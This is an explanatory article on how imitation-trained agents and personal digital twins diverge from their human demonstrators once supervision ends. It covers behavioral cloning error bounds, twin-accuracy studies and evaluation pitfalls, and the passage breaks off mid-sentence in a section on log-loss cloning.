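# What happens to imitation-trained agents once the human demonstrator stops supervising

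## Learning from a demonstrator, and what changes at handover

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by copying recorded behavior. The agent is called the imitator (or learner, or student), and it copies the demonstrator (or expert, or teacher). In robotics the demonstrator is often a person steering the machine by remote control, but Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, also counts scripted controllers and previously trained models as demonstrators.

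During training, developers can often ask the demonstrator for the right action. Handover is the point after which the demonstrator no longer labels, corrects or reviews what the imitator does. The imitator keeps acting, but its choices may no longer be the ones the demonstrator would make.

### A manager's purchase decisions

Suppose a manager has spent three years approving her department's purchase requests, rejecting them, or sending them back for a second quote. Her company trains an assistant on the log of those decisions, and the assistant then starts answering requests in her place.

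The situation, or state, is everything the assistant can see when it decides: the item, the price, the supplier, what remains of the quarter's budget. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation, written π(a | s). The manager has a policy too, in the sense that she would do something with any request put in front of her, though nobody can write the rule down. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run:

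τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T)

The number of steps, T, is the horizon. If a run is one quarter and the department files 300 requests, the horizon is 300.

The simplest way to train the assistant is behavioral cloning. Developers cut the log into M separate pairs of situation and action, then adjust the policy's parameters θ until it predicts the manager's action from the situation. With a fixed menu of actions, the usual quantity to minimize is

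L(θ) = −(1/M) Σ ln π_θ(aⱼ | sⱼ)

A pair adds about 0.1 to the sum if the assistant gives the manager's actual choice a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives that choice a probability of 0.1. The formula treats the pairs as independent, so, as Santana points out, it leaves out how consecutive actions depend on each other.

Each purchase decision affects later ones. If the assistant approves slightly too many monitors in April, then by June the budget is lower than the manager ever let it fall, and staff who have noticed are requesting more monitors. The log has almost no examples of these conditions. Covariate shift is this difference between the situations in the training data and those the imitator's own actions lead to. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) express it with two distributions. Behavioral cloning minimizes error over the situations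 that the demonstrator's policy produces, while the deployed imitator meets the situations that its own policy produces. Early mistakes can lead to situations where further mistakes are more likely. This is called compounding error, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the horizon.

A log can also misrepresent how the manager handles requests. If she settled the awkward ones by phone, only the easy ones are on file. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, focus on such mismatches, which come from biased data collection or incomplete trajectories. They also call these covariate shift, though the mismatches are already present on the assistant's first day.

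On-policy data comes from situations the imitator itself reached, so three years of the manager's own decisions contain none. To collect some, the assistant has to handle requests for a while, and someone has to label each one with the right answer. *PredActor* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, separates three choices: who visits the situation, who supplies the label, and whether the pair joins the training set. In DAgger, a method for correcting imitators during training, the imitator visits the situations and the demonstrator labels them. After handover, the assistant still reaches new situations every working day, but no one labels them.

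### Robots, language-model agents and digital twins

Robot policies are the oldest of the imitators considered here. They learn from a demonstrator, usually a human operator, which movement to make given a set of camera images and joint positions. When the robot acts, a slightly crooked grasp changes the camera images it receives next. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, concludes that low imitation error does not guarantee success once a robot acts on the results of its own movements.

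Language-model agents can learn from traces, which are records of another agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. Li and colleagues train models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to repair software, with a larger language model, rather than a human, as the demonstrator. They define the situation as the whole interaction so far, so a mistake at step three is still part of the situation at step thirty. Because the demonstrator doesn't tire, their method can ask it for the right action at every turn the student reaches. No manager would review purchase requests that closely, so these results are weak evidence of how an imitator fares on a busy human's occasional corrections.

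A digital twin here is a language model given or trained on one person's data to answer or act as that person would. The purchasing assistant is one if its job is to decide as the manager would. Many twins don't use behavioral cloning. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier twins whose builders put two hours of interview transcripts, or the answers to a 500-question survey, in the model's prompt. The paper's own system imitates one of the paper's authors and can search ten years of that author's messages. Friends and colleagues who chatted with both the author and the system identified the author in 13 of 20 rounds, a result that can't be distinguished from guessing in so small a sample.

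Sounding like someone is different from deciding like them, though. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a separate study, also built on a private message archive, in which fine-tuning (further training on the person's data) better captured everyday chat style, while retrieval and memory methods did better on opinions and preferences, which matter more for purchase requests.

### Serving a person and replicating her

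An assistant can work for the manager without copying her. Wellyanto and colleagues write that "personalized agents are tools customized for you; personal agents replicate you." Suppose the manager turns down every request for a standing desk because she remembers what they cost ten years ago. An assistant built to serve her would check the current price and perhaps approve the request, while one built to replicate her would refuse. Human demonstrators also hesitate, contradict themselves and make mistakes, and a faithful copy does the same.

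*Work Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between professional competence, which concerns the quality of the work, and personal fidelity, which concerns whose judgment the system represents. Two competent analysts can read the same records and reach different conclusions. The paper proposes testing a twin on held-out cases that the person decided from comparable information, and comparing it with a second agent that knows only the person's preferences. If a manager's twin predicts her decisions no better than an assistant with a list of her likes and dislikes, there is little reason to believe it has captured how she weighs a case.

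Medicine has worked with this distinction for much longer, because relatives and doctors must decide for patients who no longer can. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate chooses what the patient would have chosen. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* explains that under the best-interests standard, the surrogate chooses whatever most promotes the patient's well-being. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgment into a "counterfactual question" about what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances and the ethical claim that the surrogate should act on the answer. An imitator can at most help with the counterfactual question. The manager's company must decide whether it *should* want her exact habits preserved.

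*From Role to Person* (2026) describes "twin agents" that make a person's expertise available to colleagues but must never impersonate that person or commit actions on their behalf. The purchasing assistant would break these rules by approving any order in the manager's name.

What counts as a fault depends on the agent's aim. Departing from the manager's habits is an error if the agent is meant to replicate her, but may be an improvement if it is meant to serve her.

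### Supervision ends by degrees

The manager will probably withdraw her supervision in stages, and each stage removes a different kind of evidence about how far the assistant's behavior has diverged from hers.

| What has stopped | What the manager still does | What can still reveal a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Overrules decisions she dislikes | Her overrulings |
| Corrections | Reads decisions without changing them | Her opinion of what she reads |
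| Review | Answers if someone asks her | Her answers to test cases |
| All contact | Nothing | Old records |

Handover is complete once review has stopped. Losing contact altogether is a harsher condition, because nobody can then reopen the question.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role they leave to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver steps in only when the agent cannot proceed alone, for example because it lacks a password or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise change what the agent does. An agent can therefore stop receiving corrections while a user still reviews its activity.

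Review can also end without anyone deciding to end it. Feng and colleagues warn of approvers who lose interest and rubber-stamp. A manager who clicks "approve" forty times a day without reading has handed control to the assistant, even if the company's workflow chart still shows her as the reviewer. Attentive reviewers can be influenced too. Earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that AI suggestions can affect what people write and the opinions they express, even when those people keep the final say. A manager who reads the assistant's verdict before forming her own may drift toward it, and the two would then agree more often even if the assistant were no better at copying her judgment.

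Supervision also does not always decline steadily. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of its coding agent, in which experienced users moved away from approving each action but interrupted more often when something looked unusual.

In the most extreme cases, the person being modelled can no longer be consulted. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a posthumous avatar trained on a fixed archive. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends a proposal to fine-tune a language model on an incapacitated patient's own data to predict which treatment the patient would have wanted. Both models can be checked only against records made before the person died or lost capacity.

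### Success, match and endorsement

There are at least three ways to judge one of the assistant's decisions. The first is whether the purchase works out, meaning the equipment arrives, does its job and fits the budget. The second is whether the decision matches what the manager would have done. This is what fidelity usually means, though any figure for it depends on how it is measured. The third is whether the manager endorses the decision when someone shows it to her. The evidence is against using any one of these as a proxy for the others.

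Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested whether policies that match a human operator's actions more closely also succeed more often. The task was to pick up a green ball with a cheap robot arm and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four types of policy on 12 to 200 of the operator's demonstrations, measured how far each policy's actions fell from the operator's on 25 demonstrations kept out of training, and then ran the policies 930 times on the real arm. The policy with the lowest error on those 25 demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 110 runs.

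Part of that reversal is an artifact, because the policies' errors covered different numbers of future steps and errors grow with distance into the future. But two of the policies covered the same number of steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, while their success rates were 38% and 73%. Nearly all of the difference in success came from runs in which the arm never left its resting position. That failure could not show up in the errors on held-out demonstrations, because the operator always moved. The purchasing log has the same limitation if it records only requests the manager answered, since an assistant that left some requests unanswered could still score perfectly on it.

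An agent can also succeed without matching the demonstrator. In the software tasks that Li and colleagues use, a run counts as solved if the final patch passes the relevant tests, whether or not the demonstrator would have written a similar one. Likewise, the assistant could keep the department well equipped and under budget with suppliers the manager would never have used.

A demonstrator's "yes, that looks right" is weak evidence that she would have made the same decision unprompted, even though her endorsement seems to be the most direct check. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. On some trials, the next page showed them the response they had rejected, labeled as their own choice, and asked them to justify it. They failed to detect 91% of 200 such swaps. One participant, who had just chosen the other answer, praised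 the accuracy of a text that called Lucifer a planet. Wu cites a lower rate of missed swaps, 67%, for moral attitudes. The participants had no stake in the texts, which strangers had written, so a manager looking at her own budget would presumably notice more.

A better design collects the person's answers separately from the agent's. The interview guide in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), which concerns household energy decisions, includes a question about how well the agent represents the person. The agent also answers survey questions that the person later answers on their own. This gives separate numbers for how strongly people endorse their agent and how closely its answers match theirs, so any gap between the two is visible.

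### Where divergence comes from

Take match as the yardstick and suppose a year has passed since handover. If the assistant now decides a request differently from the manager, then either it also differs from the manager as she was at handover, or she has changed her mind since. Counted over the requests the assistant now receives, this gives an upper limit:

disagreement with the manager today ≤ disagreement with the manager at handover + share of requests on which she has changed her mind

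The assistant's disagreement with the judgment the manager held at handover has two parts. Some of it existed on the first day, because the log was short or skewed or the model fitted it badly. The rest appeared as the assistant's own approvals and refusals changed the budget and the kinds of requests people file. Outside events, such as a supplier doubling its prices, can add to this second part. In a hypothetical case, the assistant departs from that judgment on 5% of requests at handover and 9% of requests a year later. The manager has by then changed her mind about 6% of the later requests, so the assistant disagrees with her current judgment on at most 15% of them. The figure may be lower, because some of her new opinions may match the assistant's departures from her old ones.

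An imitator can thus diverge from its demonstrator because it already differed from her at handover, because its own actions widened the gap, or because she changed. Developers can estimate the gap at handover beforehand by testing the assistant on some of the manager's decisions that they kept out of training. To see whether the gap has grown, someone must get her judgment on requests the assistant has received since handover. To see whether she has changed, someone must ask her to decide old cases again.

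Whether her change of mind should count depends on which version of her the assistant is meant to copy. The predictor for incapacitated patients is meant to predict the values a patient held when last autonomous, so the last term, the change of mind, drops out by definition. A company that wants purchases decided as its manager would decide them this year still has to account for changes in the manager's views.

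## How close a copy of a person is when supervision ends

Researchers have tested digital twins of several thousand people on answers the twins had not seen, so there is fairly good evidence of how closely a copy matches its human demonstrator when supervision ends. Most of that evidence concerns survey answers, though, such as opinions about taxes, which are different from decisions about monitors.

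### How builders make a twin

Nearly every twin starts as a general-purpose language model, and the simplest way to make it resemble someone is to put that person's data in the prompt. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours, following a script that other researchers had written about people's life stories and social views, and adding its own follow-up questions. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words. In the November 2026 version of the paper, the researchers gave each transcript to Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's language model, and told it to answer as that person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) instead used each person's answers to more than 500 survey questions on demographics,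 personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences.

A transcript can help the model predict a person's survey answers even when it doesn't contain them. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for instance, probably has no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, and that the answer can be inferred for about four in ten. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy on the main survey only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it to 68.7%. The model seems to have relied more on the facts people mentioned than on how they phrased them.

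Some archives are too large for a prompt, so builders let the system search them. Wellyanto and colleagues used an archive of 434,085 messages. Their system splits it into chunks of 500 tokens (word fragments), finds the 50 chunks closest in meaning to the current chat, and adds them to the prompt along with a personality profile, notes on writing habits and a short autobiography. This works best when the person has written about the subject before, since otherwise the 50 closest chunks may have little to do with it.

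Fine-tuning changes the model itself. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on people's message histories. The input was the conversation so far and the target was the person's real reply, which makes this behavioral cloning with text messages as the actions.

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on one volunteer's ten years of private messages. Asked about favorite films, the fine-tuned model gave a short, casual reply in the volunteer's style, naming only genres. The retrieval system named *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like the volunteer. Systems that combined fine-tuning with retrieval or a memory did best. Scores improved with longer message histories up to about eight years, then leveled off and dipped slightly, perhaps because the oldest messages no longer described the volunteer well.

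Unlike a researcher who can commission interviews, a company with a purchasing log has to use whatever records it already keeps. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) tested this case in *Synthetic Personalities* with 500 respondents from a long-running German household panel. Twins that received a person's raw answers were more accurate than twins that received a written summary of them, at least when the prompt included all the available data. The gains shrank as the researchers added less informative questions. Their best twin was 78.8% accurate on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses.

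### What two hours of interview add

Park and colleagues also gave their participants the General Social Survey (a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances), a personality questionnaire and five economic games played for real money. Two weeks later the participants repeated all of it, to measure test-retest agreement, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked again. On the General Social Survey it was 79.5%. Two weeks is too short for many of these attitudes to change, so most of the differing answers probably reflect inconsistency rather than new opinions.

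The twins answered 150 of the survey's questions. The researchers had removed 27 others for overlapping with the interview script, and they withheld each person's answer to any question they were testing. The accuracy figures in the table are the researchers', and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% | Progress from 59.3% to 79.5% |
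|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey, fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A twin given only someone's age, gender, race and similar facts did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. Interviews and surveys each added about nine points, and together they added about twelve.

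The 75.2% comes from Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open-weight model that Park and colleagues trained on *other* participants' answers to the questions it would face. A company with one purchasing manager has no such data, because there aren't a thousand other managers who have ruled on the same requests. The 72.8% figure is therefore more relevant to a twin of one person.

Richer data also improved predictions of personality. The correlation between twins' and participants' trait scores rose from 0.73 with demographics alone to 0.86 with interview and survey data. When participants retook the test themselves, their scores correlated at 0.95 with their original ones.

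Adding interview and survey data did not help the twins predict choices in the economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger or pay into a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey added. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. So the twins were never clearly better than a guess that ignores the individual, however much background the prompt included. This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants a twin to spend money, because the games were the tasks in which participants' choices had financial consequences.

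Three of the paper's authors have since cofounded Simile, which develops simulations of human behavior, and another holds equity in it. They report that they completed the design, data collection and first analyses before the company was founded. The abstract includes the weak results on the games.

### What a score of 92% hides

Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own test-retest agreement. For the twins with interview and survey data this gives

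72.8 / 79.5 ≈ 0.92

The reasoning is sensible, because nobody should expect a copy to predict a person better than she predicts herself. But "92% as good as the person" is easy to misread.

Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%, with no knowledge of the individual. Measured from that baseline, the twin covers about two thirds of the distance to the person's own consistency, which is a real achievement but less than 92% suggests.

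The normalized score can also exceed 100%. Suppose someone says yes to a question nine times in ten, at random. Two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a twin that always says yes will match her 90% of the time. The twin's normalized score is then 110% (0.90 / 0.82), even though it never reproduces her occasional no.

The ratio also treats all disagreements alike. A person who changes her answer after two weeks may not have cared much about the question, whereas her twin can be wrong about something she has believed for thirty years. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examined this using Twin-2K-500, the public dataset behind Peng and colleagues' twins, in which people answered some questions twice. Most of what the twins missed was stable across the two occasions, so human inconsistency doesn't explain it.

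The same researchers rebuilt the normalized score on which those twins had scored well. The twins reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, but predicting the average answer to each question for everyone reached 92.6%. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality from people's writing, similarly concludes that a low average error does not show that a model has captured the individual.

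Many articles quote a figure of 85% for Park and colleagues' twins. According to Ahn and colleagues, this figure comes from the first version of the paper and is normalized by how often people repeat their own answers. If people repeat about four fifths of their answers, a score of 85% means the twins matched about 68% of answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites 86%, which comes from an intermediate version and refers to interview and survey combined. The model also changed between versions, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5, so the figures from the three versions don't all measure the same system.

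### Why accuracy and correlation tell different stories

Peng and colleagues invited people from Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and used two main measures to compare their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes.

Accuracy was one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the answer scale. A near miss counts as partly correct, so these figures can't be compared with the exact matches in the table above. Twins with the full 500 answers scored 0.748 and twins with only demographics scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

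The correlation, calculated across people for each outcome separately, shows whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that gave higher answers. It averaged 0.197 for full twins, 0.145 for twins based on demographics, and 0.080 for twins with no personal information. The extra data clearly raised the correlation, but 0.197 is still low. The paper compares it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

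In an example adapted from the paper, two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have, on a scale from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other answers 4.

| | First person | Second person | Average miss | Order correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's answers | 2 | 4 | | |
| Twins with demographics | 3 | 3 | 1 point | No, they tie |
| Twins with full data | 3 | 5 | 1 point | Yes |

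The full data improved the ranking but did not bring the average answer any closer. The reverse can also happen, because a twin that always gives the average answer makes small errors but does not distinguish one person from another.

The correlation also depends on how researchers calculate it. An earlier version of Park and colleagues' paper reported much higher values, but Peng and colleagues point out that this version correlated each person's answers with her twin's *across questions*. Most people agree more with "parents should love their children" than with "taxes should double", so a twin that only gives the average person's answers will score well on that measure.

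Ahn and colleagues separate these effects by splitting each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + her particular view of this question + noise

In the purchasing example, managers in general approve most monitors. This manager's general tendency may be to be a little stricter than others about everything, while her dislike of standing desks is a particular view. In Twin-2K-500, particular views made up 54.8% of the variation around the average answers, general tendencies 6.4%, and noise 38.8%. People therefore differ mostly in their particular views. The twins recovered about a tenth of that difference, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

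The twins did use the information they had about each person. When the researchers reassigned each person's predictions to someone else in the same study, the small link between predicted and actual deviations almost vanished. Fine-tuning weakened the link in the two cases they could test, even though in one of them it made the twins' answers nearly as varied as human answers. A set of twins can therefore give realistically varied answers while assigning views to the wrong people.

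These results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, whose best twins beat the most common answer by more than thirteen points. The most likely explanation is that Park and colleagues' test questions were closer to the data behind the twins. Their survey twins were given a person's other answers to the same survey, while Peng and colleagues asked about new topics. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within Twin-2K-500. The twins recovered far more of people's particular views on ten policy questions than on 29 other questions, where they recovered almost nothing. Newer models may also explain part of the difference, although none of the other models Peng and colleagues tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did better overall than GPT-4.1.

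If that explanation is right, a purchasing twin would decide much as the manager would on the kinds of request that are common in her log, and much as an average manager would on everything else. The variety of requests in the log would then matter more than the log's length.

### Five distortions

An error that always leans the same way is more serious than a random one, since it doesn't cancel out over many decisions. Peng and colleagues describe five patterns in how their twins went wrong:

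- The twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers of the model with no personal data than to those of their own humans.
- They relied on stereotypes. A twin with 500 answers behaved more like a twin that knew only the person's demographics than like the person.
- They represented some people better than others. Accuracy was higher for those with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
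- They had leanings of their own. For example, they trusted other people more than their humans did and were more accepting of algorithmic hiring.
- They were too rational and knew too much. On questions with correct answers they tended toward perfect scores, and they missed some well-known human biases unless the test closely followed a famous experiment.

Better data fixes some of this. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, including several of these, and found that adding interviews and surveys closed about half the gap for seven. With the richer data, a twin's answers also matched its own person's more often than they matched a generic simulation's (73% against 64%), reversing the first pattern. Neither richer prompts nor fine-tuning reduced the eighth distortion, excessive rationality in the economic games.

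That last failure could be hard to see in purchasing. If a manager stays loyal to a slightly expensive supplier, her twin might switch to the cheapest one. The twin would then be an inaccurate copy of her, but the switch would look like a good decision, so nobody reviewing the accounts would have a reason to complain.

### Tests by people who know the person

Another approach is to ask friends. Guo and colleagues had seven people who had known a volunteer for at least three years rank a shuffled set of replies to each prompt, one genuine and the rest from five different twins. They ranked the genuine reply first more often than any twin's, with a statistically significant lead over the best twin. Five strangers given a short profile of the volunteer did the same task and preferred one of the twins to the real person. Strangers can evidently judge whether a reply sounds human, but not whether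 it sounds like her. The study had only one volunteer, and its twins ran on a small model with 7 billion parameters.

Shi and colleagues ran more than a thousand three-minute chats in which 114 people talked either to someone they knew or to an imitation of that person. The best fine-tuned model passed as the person in 44% of chats, and the best prompted model in 25%. The real people passed as themselves in only 71%.

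The Personal Imitation Game, from Wellyanto and colleagues, is harder for the imitator because the judge talks to two players at once and must pick the real one. Besides the 20 rounds against the author it copied, the system played ten against the author's friends, who were also imitating the author. Judges chose the system in seven of those ten, which isn't distinguishable from chance either. The human baseline isn't distinguishable from chance, with judges identifying their friend in 17 of 30 rounds that involved no AI.

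The head-to-head rounds do not show that the system equals the author. Judges identified the real author 65% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 82%. That range is compatible with pure guessing, but also with friends identifying the author four times in five. The author was also answering two chats at once, which may have made them easier to imitate. If friends can barely tell two humans apart in a ten-minute chat about rescuing an elephant, such a test is easy to pass.

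The judges' comments are more informative than the scores. The judges noticed too many emojis and a repeated catchphrase. One judge called the other player incompetent and got no reply, which seemed suspicious because the real author "would've pushed back". The system had been instructed to stay on topic, which may partly explain its silence. Still, a purchasing manager's job consists largely of pushing back, and a twin that has her jokes but not her stubbornness would approve many requests for monitors that she would refuse.

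In *TwinVoice*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the abilities needed to imitate a person, using a benchmark drawn from social media posts, chat messages and characters in novels. Across the models they tested, word choice and consistency of opinion scored highest, while tone and recall of past events scored lowest.

### Twins that judge on someone's behalf

In the study closest to the purchasing case, AI twins make a judgment. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, used recorded video calls between strangers, who afterwards rated how much they liked each other from 1 to 7. For 355 pairs (710 people), they built a twin of each person from that person's other calls, had each pair's twins talk, and compared the twins' ratings with the real people's.

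The twins' simulated conversations were almost as useful to the model as the real ones for predicting how much a pair liked each other. The twins' ratings after the simulated talk correlated with the pair's real liking at 0.277. When the same model read the transcript of the real call instead, the correlation was 0.321, which was not significantly higher.

The twins' judgments matched those of the real people poorly. When the twins read the real calls, they correctly picked which of two people had liked the other more in only 53 to 54% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Comparing the two people's past ratings of other partners gave the right answer in 56%. The twins also rated partners lower, at about 4.4 on average, compared with 6.0 for the real people.

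Training the twins to talk more like their owners made their predictions worse in an exploratory second round, largely because the retrained twins began repeating whole sentences. Telling a twin its owner's average past rating corrected the harshness, but the twin then relied heavily on that number. When the researchers gave it someone else's average instead, the correlation between its ratings and its owner's dropped to almost zero.

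Ye and colleagues had more success with a small statistical model that combined the twin's impressions of the conversation with the owner's past ratings. Trained on other real calls, it predicted how well a pair would get on modestly better than questionnaires and past ratings did. But on who liked whom more, it scored about 61% with or without the twin's impressions. The twin helped the model interpret the conversation, but the information specific to the owner came from her past ratings. Each person had only one to three of these, and a manager with three years of decisions offers far more to learn from.

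A company could use separate models for the two jobs. A language model would read the request, and a model fitted to the manager's past decisions would estimate what she would do with it. None of these studies tested this with purchases.

### What one-off answers leave untested

All of these tests are easy to score because the researchers choose each situation, and the twin's answer has little or no effect on the next one. A twin that gets question 12 of a survey wrong still faces the same question 13, whereas a purchasing twin's mistakes change the budget for its later decisions. Even the conversations with real people last ten minutes or less, so they can't reveal persona drift, in which a model's assigned character fades as a conversation goes on.

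Surveys also require an answer, while the manager can ask for a second quote, phone the supplier or leave a request until Monday. Knowing when to do so is part of her judgment. A twin could match every approval and refusal in a test without ever learning to postpone a decision.

Accuracy scores weight every mistake equally, or by its distance on a seven-point scale, rather than by its consequences. A twin that departs from the manager on 15 of 300 requests in a quarter scores 95%. It gets that score whether the 15 requests are all for keyboards or are the largest orders, in which case it may have misdirected most of the budget. The researchers' own standard of comparison, a retest after two weeks, also can't show how far the person's views will move over a year.

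*Work Agents* proposes a test on decisions that someone actually made at work, but none of the studies above runs it. A company could run it on the purchasing log before handover, weighting each disagreement between the twin and the manager by the money involved. But the result would only cover the budget as the manager left it, and the twin changes the budget from its first approval onward.

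## How small copying errors grow over a long run

If a purchasing assistant departs from the manager's choice on only one request in a thousand, how well it does over a year depends largely on what each slip leads to. Researchers have proved that the total error can stay flat as runs get longer and that it can grow exponentially, under different assumptions about the demonstrator, the imitator and the task.

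### Where the square comes from

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the result behind the common claim that cloning errors grow with the square of the horizon. Let ε be the imitator's error rate on the demonstrator's states. This is the chance, averaged over the steps of a run, that the imitator picks a different action in a situation the demonstrator reached. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then over a run of T steps

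expected cost of the imitator ≤ expected cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

Until its first slip, the imitator has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in a situation the demonstrator could have reached, where ε applies. Adding up the error rates of the T steps gives a chance of at most Tε that the imitator slips at all during the run. After the first slip, it may be in a situation unlike any in the log, where ε no longer applies. The proof therefore uses the worst case, a loss of 1 at every remaining step, which totals at most T. Multiplying this total by the chance of a slip gives an expected loss of at most T²ε.

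The total reaches T²ε only if all the errors fall on the first step. If errors are rare and equally likely at every step, the first one comes about halfway through on average, and the total is closer to half of T²ε.

The quadratic growth can actually occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. In training the model receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last output, so one wrong output tends to make the next one wrong too. For ε = 0.001, the formula quoted in the paper gives about 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 items and about 284 over 1,000.

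### What one slip costs

Suppose the assistant has an error rate of 0.001 at every step, and a single slip spoils every later decision in the run. It might sign the department up with the wrong supplier on terms that nobody can cancel. The chance that a slip has happened by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, so the expected number of wrong steps is

Σ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ], summed from t = 1 to T

Suppose instead that each slip spoils only five decisions. The assistant approves one monitor too many, gets the next four requests slightly wrong, and is then back where the manager would have been. The expected number of wrong decisions is about 5Tε.

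| Requests in the run | Worst case, T²ε | A slip is never repaired | A slip costs five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 300 | 90 | 41 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 | 5 |

A run ten times as long has ten times as many wrong steps if the effects of each slip fade, and 75 times as many if they persist. The error rate on held-out decisions is the same in both cases, so a company that tests its assistant on the manager's old decisions and finds 99.9% agreement can't tell whether to expect 5 wrong decisions in the next thousand or 368.

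The property that separates these cases is recoverability. Ross and colleagues measure it with a number, u, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. An extra monitor has a small u, because the manager can cut back next month. A contract that nobody can cancel may have a u close to T. They then prove that

expected cost of the imitator ≤ expected cost of the demonstrator + uTε′

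where ε′ is the error rate in the situations that *the imitator* reaches. To see why, start with a run in which the manager makes all T decisions. Then let the assistant make the first decision and the manager the rest, then let the assistant make the first two, and so on until the assistant makes all of them. Each of these T changes adds at most u times the chance that the assistant errs on the decision it has just taken over.

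A small u means only that the manager could get back on track after a mistake. Faced with an overspent budget, she might freeze all orders until July. A cloned assistant whose training log contains no overspent budgets may keep approving orders. So a small u does not protect a cloned imitator unless the imitator has also learned how to recover. DAgger teaches recovery through the demonstrator's labels, and its error bound grows only linearly with T when u is small.

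If the company cares only about matching the manager, each mismatch counts as a loss of 1, and u is at most 1. The expected number of mismatches is then T times ε′. But the company can't estimate ε′ from the manager's log, because the log contains no on-policy data, meaning records of the agent acting on its own.

### How log loss can remove the penalty for long runs

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under certain conditions, even plain behavioral cloning incurs no penalty for the length of the run if developers train it with log loss, the −ln π(a | s) term from the first section. For more than a decade before that, the quadratic bound was a standard reason to think that cloning from recorded demonstrations alone must do badly on long tasks.

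Adding the log probabilities that the imitator assigns to the demonstrator's actions along one recorded run gives the log probability that it would have made the same entire sequence of choices. Minimizing log loss therefore means choosing the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most likely. Suppose the demonstrator and every candidate policy are deterministic, meaning that each always takes the same action in the same situation. A candidate that contradicts even one recorded action then gives that run a probability of zero, so minimizing log loss rules it out.

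A candidate agent that would depart from the demonstrator somewhere in 1% of runs has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 23,000, of agreeing with her on all of 1,000 recorded runs. The number of steps in a run doesn't affect this chance, as long as the share of runs containing any departure stays at 1%.

The same idea limits the damage after deployment. Until the first disagreement, a run by the imitator and a run by the demonstrator are identical, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. The analysis can move from the demonstrator's situations to the imitator's without the extra factor of T. For a deterministic demonstrator, Foster and colleagues obtain

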